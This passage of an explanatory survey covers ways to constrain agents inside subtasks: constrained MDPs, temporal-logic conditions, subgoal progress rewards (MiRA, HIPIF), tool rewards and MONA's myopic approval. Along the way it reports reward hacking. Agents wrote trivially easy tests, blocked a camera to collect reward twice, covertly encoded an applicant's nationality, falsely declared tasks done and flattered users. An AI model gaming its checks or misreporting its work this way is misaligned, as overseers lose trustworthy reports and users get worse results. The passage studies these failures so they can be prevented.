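$$\log_2 70\approx 6.1\text{ bits}$$

while ruling out the 36 that break the vase takes only

$$\log_2\frac{70}{34}\approx 1.0\text{ bit}$$

The agent would still have 34 equally fast routes to choose from, but somebody has to think of the vase before the agent reaches it.

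## What can constrain behaviour inside a subtask, and at what cost?

Someone who cares how an agent gets the wood has to supply more than the subtask's name, and the most direct option is to name more subtasks.

### Smaller subtasks

On the grid with the vase, the wood is four steps right and four up, so the agent has 70 shortest routes. If the person adds a subtask to reach a cell halfway, three steps right and one up, the agent can get to that cell in four ways and go on to the wood in four ways, which leaves 16 routes. Adding another cell midway through each half leaves 4. If the person names every cell along the way, only one route remains.

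At that point the list is a complete demonstration. Each subtask lasts one step, so naming the next cell amounts to naming the action "right" or "up". High-level and low-level labels are identical, and the agent has nothing to work out. Labelling a failed episode would take more than twice as much work as giving the actions directly, by the effort count used for guided DAgger, because the expert both names and inspects every step.

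A few well-placed subtasks can still be worth adding. Naming one cell as a subtask is enough to keep the agent away from the vase, if the person knows the vase is there. But that cell might contain lava on the next map, and the agent needs a subpolicy for each added subtask.

Researchers who train language models to reason have gone much further towards supervising single steps. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, while an ordinary reward model scores only the finished answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how people judged every reasoning step for PRM800K, an early large collection. Later projects replaced the people with automatic estimates, for instance by having a program complete the solution many times from a given step and count how often the answer is right. According to research the paper cites, such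 estimates are often worse than human labels.

They can also miss damage that a human judge might catch, because they rate a step by how often it leads to the right result. A step that broke something on the way to the planks could still get the highest score.

### Conditions that must hold throughout

Instead of prescribing a route, a person can specify what must not happen on any route. The standard formalism is the *constrained MDP*, which has a cost $c$ as well as a reward. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to

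$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t)\Big]\le d$$

where $d$ is the limit that the designer sets. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to an agent with a meta-controller and a low-level policy, and the limit covers the cost that both run up over the episode. If every step in a forbidden place costs 1 and $d$ is 0, the agent may never enter one.

A limit above zero restricts only the average. With $d=1$, an agent could stay safe in nine episodes and spend ten steps somewhere forbidden in the tenth. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces CoSHRL, a method that can instead limit the average cost of the worst episodes. Its upper level searches for a route within the limit, using the lower level's estimates of the cost of moving between nearby states, so the user can change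 the limit without retraining the agent.

A designer could also subtract a penalty from the reward, but the right size is hard to find. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) point out in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* that a low collision penalty can lead to reckless movement and a high one can discourage exploration. In *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (2024), for example, the designers had to choose how many points the robot loses per time step (1) and per collision (100). With these values, on reward alone, it would be worth hitting something to save more than 100 steps. They also had to choose a separate cost of 1 that applies whenever the robot is within 0.3 metres of an obstacle.

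*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) compares penalties with hard constraints on simulated control tasks that have no subtasks. Even with the best of the penalties tried, the agent still violated the constraints. With a *safety layer*, which corrects actions before the agent carries them out, the agent learned faster and had 0 violations in every task. This is a strong result for the constraints the layer contained, but it doesn't cover hazards that nobody had written down.

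### Conditions that change with the stage

Some conditions should apply only during part of a task. A robot that always keeps 0.3 metres from every obstacle will never pick up a cup. *Linear temporal logic* can express such conditions, with the operators $\Diamond$ for "eventually" and $\Box$ for "always". A careful version of "make planks" would be

$$\Diamond(\text{wood}\wedge\Diamond\,\text{toolshed})\;\wedge\;\Box\,\neg\text{broken}$$

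which requires the agent to get wood, later use the toolshed, and never break anything.

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, translate such a formula into a diagram of stages, much like a reward machine. For each stage, a program derives one condition that must hold throughout and another that must eventually come true for the agent to move on. The agent learns two estimates for every action. $Q^r$ predicts its future reward, and $Q^c$ predicts the lowest safety value it will reach from then on, where a negative value means a violation. With the usual threshold of 0, it chooses

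$$\arg\max_{a:\;Q^c(s,a)>0} Q^r(s,a)$$

which is the most rewarding of the actions it expects to be safe. In a sum of costs, a brief violation may fit within the limit. In a minimum, one bad step is enough to make the value negative.

Methods based on reward machines often end the episode when a violation occurs, which Manganaris and colleagues call brittle in complex settings. One reason is that an agent that has never found the reward loses nothing when an episode ends early, so it has no incentive to avoid the violation. Their own method outperformed its baselines, including reward machines, on a range of simulated control tasks, and it also controlled a real six-jointed arm in a cluttered cabinet. However, $Q^c$ is learned, so it may be wrong in unfamiliar states.

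Ending the attempt still has practical advantages on a physical robot. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a robot that leaves its permitted region or range of movement fails immediately, and an automatic reset follows. The researchers set these limits themselves, but coding agents wrote the test for task completion, using only a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. For inserting a pin, the test combines visual alignment, gripper height and estimated force. The same approach could presumably produce a detector for broken plates, given recordings of them.

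An agent might also infer the conditions from what experts avoid. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, forbid behaviour that would have earned a high reward but that the expert chose not to use. With few demonstrations, the method tends to forbid everything the expert didn't happen to do. Demonstrations of several tasks reduce this problem because a kitchen robot shouldn't break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table, while a habit such as reaching from the left is more likely to vary. The experiments were in simulation, and the approach can recover a condition only if the demonstrations include an opportunity to violate it.

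### Corrections where an inspection fails

Somebody who watches the agent only has to recognise a problem, not foresee it as they would when writing a condition. In guided DAgger, the expert can also mark attempts as failed if they did damage, and use the resulting action labels to teach the agent to get the wood carefully, without having to specify "careful" in advance.

The expert must be able to give the right actions, or at least demonstrate them by remote control, and must also see the damage happen. If a subpolicy does something harmful in one attempt out of 100, the expert would have to watch about 300 full attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once. The maze experiments of Le and colleagues don't show how much work this would take, because their inspections checked only whether the agent had accomplished the subtask.

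A single correction is as ambiguous as a single demonstration, so the agent would need several, with the vase in different places. In a simulator, these corrections would take only the expert's time, but on a real robot each one might also require replacing a broken vase.

### Milestones for a web agent

Another remedy, used in training language-model agents, is to reward the agent for progress between subgoals. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called MiRA. The agent works on websites by clicking, typing and scrolling, and ordinarily earns a reward only if it completes the whole task. Before training with subgoals, agents often got stuck in loops midway through a task.

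Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the subgoals, guided by two example decompositions for each category of website. For a request to open the first item on a GitLab to-do list, the subgoals are to log in, go to the list, review it, and open the item. The same model then judges which subgoals a run has completed. A separate model, trained for an earlier system called WebRL, judges the task as a whole.

MiRA turns these judgements into a progress score. If the agent completes subgoal $j$ of $K$ at step $t_j$ and the next one at step $t_{j+1}$, the score at a step $t$ in between is

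$$p_t=\frac{1}{K}\left(j+\frac{t-t_j}{t_{j+1}-t_j}\right)$$

With four subgoals, the second completed at step 6 and the third at step 10, the score at step 8 is 0.625. In the last segment, the score rises until the run ends, even if the agent completed the final subgoal earlier. A network $P$ learns to predict these scores from successful runs, and the agent receives an extra reward of

$$\alpha\,[P(s_{t+1})-P(s_t)]$$

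at each step, where $\alpha$ sets its weight. An agent that loses ground pays back what it earned. Over an episode, and without discounting, the extra rewards add up to $\alpha$ times the difference between the final and initial scores. This removes most of the incentive for the trick in Boat Race, where agents stepped back and forth over one arrow.

A classical theorem guarantees that adding a reward of the form $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ leaves the best policy unchanged if $\Phi$ depends only on the state. MiRA leaves out $\gamma$ and keeps retraining $P$, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Wang and colleagues accept this to get a signal the agent can learn from.

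They also checked how well the subgoals predict success. Runs that completed every subgoal completed the task 79 per cent of the time. The other 21 per cent contradict the assumption behind hierarchical guidance that completing every part completes the task. Only 60 per cent of successful runs completed every subgoal, which suggests that many found another route. It therefore makes sense to use these subgoals to measure progress and not as requirements.

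The benchmark, WebArena-Lite, has 165 tasks on five kinds of website. The table shows the share that Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, completed after different kinds of training:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 30.9% |
| Demonstrations, then DigiRL | 33.3% |
| Demonstrations, then WebRL | 35.1% |
| Demonstrations, then MiRA | 43.0% |

Training on demonstrations accounts for most of the rise from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent reported in the abstract. A better estimate of the milestones' contribution is about eight percentage points, or 13 tasks. MiRA without its progress reward also levelled off at about 35 per cent, averaged over three trials. Tracking progress against a checklist of subgoals helped even without training, raising the share of tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 23.0 to 32.1 per cent.

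MiRA agents got stuck in about 21 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for agents trained only on demonstrations. However, they more often wrongly declared the task finished, in about 31 per cent of runs. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the large reward for ending successfully, and partly to a judge that often checks whether the agent reached the right page without checking its answer. The milestones helped the agent reach the end of a task, so the judge's weakness had more effect.

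### Why HIPIF only penalises visible errors

MiRA depends on a stronger model to write and check its subgoals. In *HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the agent does both itself. At each step it judges whether it has completed its current subgoal. If so, it condenses that part of its history into a short record and writes the next subgoal. Otherwise it chooses another action. People provide the tasks, a prompt with the available types of action, and a test of final success.

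Rewarding this agent for every completed subgoal would invite trouble. It could write "look at the table", look at the table, declare success and collect its reward as often as it liked. HIPIF therefore never rewards a subgoal. A successful run earns 10 points and a failed one earns 0, and a step loses 0.1 for each of these errors:

- The subgoal names no object or place that is present in the environment.
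- In a successful run, a subgoal ended with a message such as "Nothing happens".
- The agent has produced the same action and received the same response for the third time within one subgoal.
- The output lacks the required format.

All of these rules except the format rule use evidence from the environment, not the agent's opinion of its own work. Diao and colleagues chose such rules to reduce reward hacking and to avoid running another model. The most the agent can gain by manipulating them is to avoid penalties. Even a step with all four penalties scores 9.6 in a successful run, while no step in a failed run scores above 0.

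Small penalties can still have a large effect, because training subtracts the average step score in a group of runs from each step's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose every run in a group fails and a tenth of the steps carry a penalty of 0.1. The penalised steps are then about 3 standard deviations below average and the rest 0.33 above. The agent can therefore learn from a group with no successes, though useless steps that avoid the penalties also become slightly more likely.

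The experiments used three text-based benchmarks. ALFWorld and VirtualHome involve household tasks, and ScienceWorld involves simple experiments. The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters:

| Method | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, no subgoals | 93.8 | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| STEP-HRL, subgoals from another model | 92.9 | – | 61.8 |
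| HIPIF | 96.1 | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| HIPIF without the subgoal penalties | 90.3 | 57.9 | 57.0 |

The penalties add between five and eight points. Without them, HIPIF does worse than GiGPO, which has no subgoals but compares the value of individual steps. With them, HIPIF solves about three more of the 134 ALFWorld test tasks than GiGPO. Two other baselines, PPO and RLOO, have exactly the same scores on all six types of ALFWorld task as HIPIF without its subgoals. This looks like a copying error, so those figures need checking.

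The rules catch only crude mistakes. A subgoal to put a missing plate in a microwave would pass the first test if the microwave were present. No penalty would discourage an agent from breaking a plate if the environment accepted the action.

### When the agent searches too much

Every added reward gives the agent something new to exploit. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, provide a direct test of this objection. Their agent is a judge that compares two long answers and picks the better one, using search tools to check facts. It earns $R_{\text{EM}}=1$ for a correct judgement and a smaller reward for selecting the right tool:

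$$R=R_{\text{EM}}+\operatorname{sign}(R_{\text{EM}})\cdot\lambda\cdot R_{\text{tool}}$$

The sign is 1 if the judgement is correct and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets no reward for a wrong judgement, however well it searched. With $\lambda=0.5$, the reward for a correct judgement with the right tool is 1.5.

Hu and colleagues then made the tool reward independent of the judgement, so a wrong judgement with the right tool could earn 0.5. The agent began to search excessively, both in training and in testing. When they removed the tool reward altogether, the agent avoided its tools and judged less accurately. The tool reward was therefore useful, but only when it depended on the judgement. The evidence for excessive searching is a training curve and a description, so the size of the effect is unclear.

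Even with this condition, an agent that already knows which answer is better earns 1.5 with a search and 1 without, so it still has an incentive to search unnecessarily. But it can no longer substitute searches for correct judgements. As a related safeguard, MiRA learns its progress scores only from successful runs.

These safeguards protect the final objective from the intermediate rewards, so they can't protect anything the final objective leaves out. If breaking a vase doesn't affect whether the agent succeeds, a run that breaks it still counts as a good source of progress scores. Linking the tool reward to a correct judgement works for OpenReward because its designers wanted correct judgements.

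### Approving each step separately

An agent can also exploit a flawed reward through several steps that look harmless individually. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to prevent this by changing how far ahead training looks. Where ordinary reinforcement learning counts all later rewards, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains each action only on

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

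where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a model or a hand-written rule, but must not base the approval on what actually happens afterwards. The agent can still follow a long plan, as long as the overseer judges each step to be sensible in advance.

In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming task and then writes code that must pass them. An automatic check rewards correct tests but doesn't measure how much they cover. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on better, held-back tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did much better on the held-back tests. Writing easy tests didn't benefit this agent, because the reward for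 passing them came one step later.

MONA also prevented an agent in a small grid world from blocking a camera to collect a reward twice, and a loan-review agent from secretly encoding an applicant's nationality for use in a later decision. In Montezuma's Revenge, the same principle would remove the incentive to lose a life to avoid a walk. The saved steps come later, so the agent would benefit only if the overseer approved of dying.

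Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. MONA will reinforce a single action that looks good but isn't, such as a chatbot flattering its user. The theorem covers only the incentives from this training, and a model may already have bad habits from earlier training. If approval depends on observed outcomes, multi-step exploitation can return.

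Short-sighted training has the same drawback as rewarding each subtask separately, which led Dietterich's robot to the nearest door instead of the better one. With MONA, the overseer would have to recognise the better door and approve of it. If the overseer doesn't know which door is better, the agent loses a good strategy along with the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought had limited consequences. They developed it for future agents whose plans people might not understand.

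How well approval constrains behaviour inside a subtask depends on what counts as a step. If the overseer approves "get wood" as a whole and the agent then learns from rewards throughout the subtask, it can still exploit those rewards through a sequence of moves. Approving every move would prevent this, but the overseer would again have to judge each primitive action.
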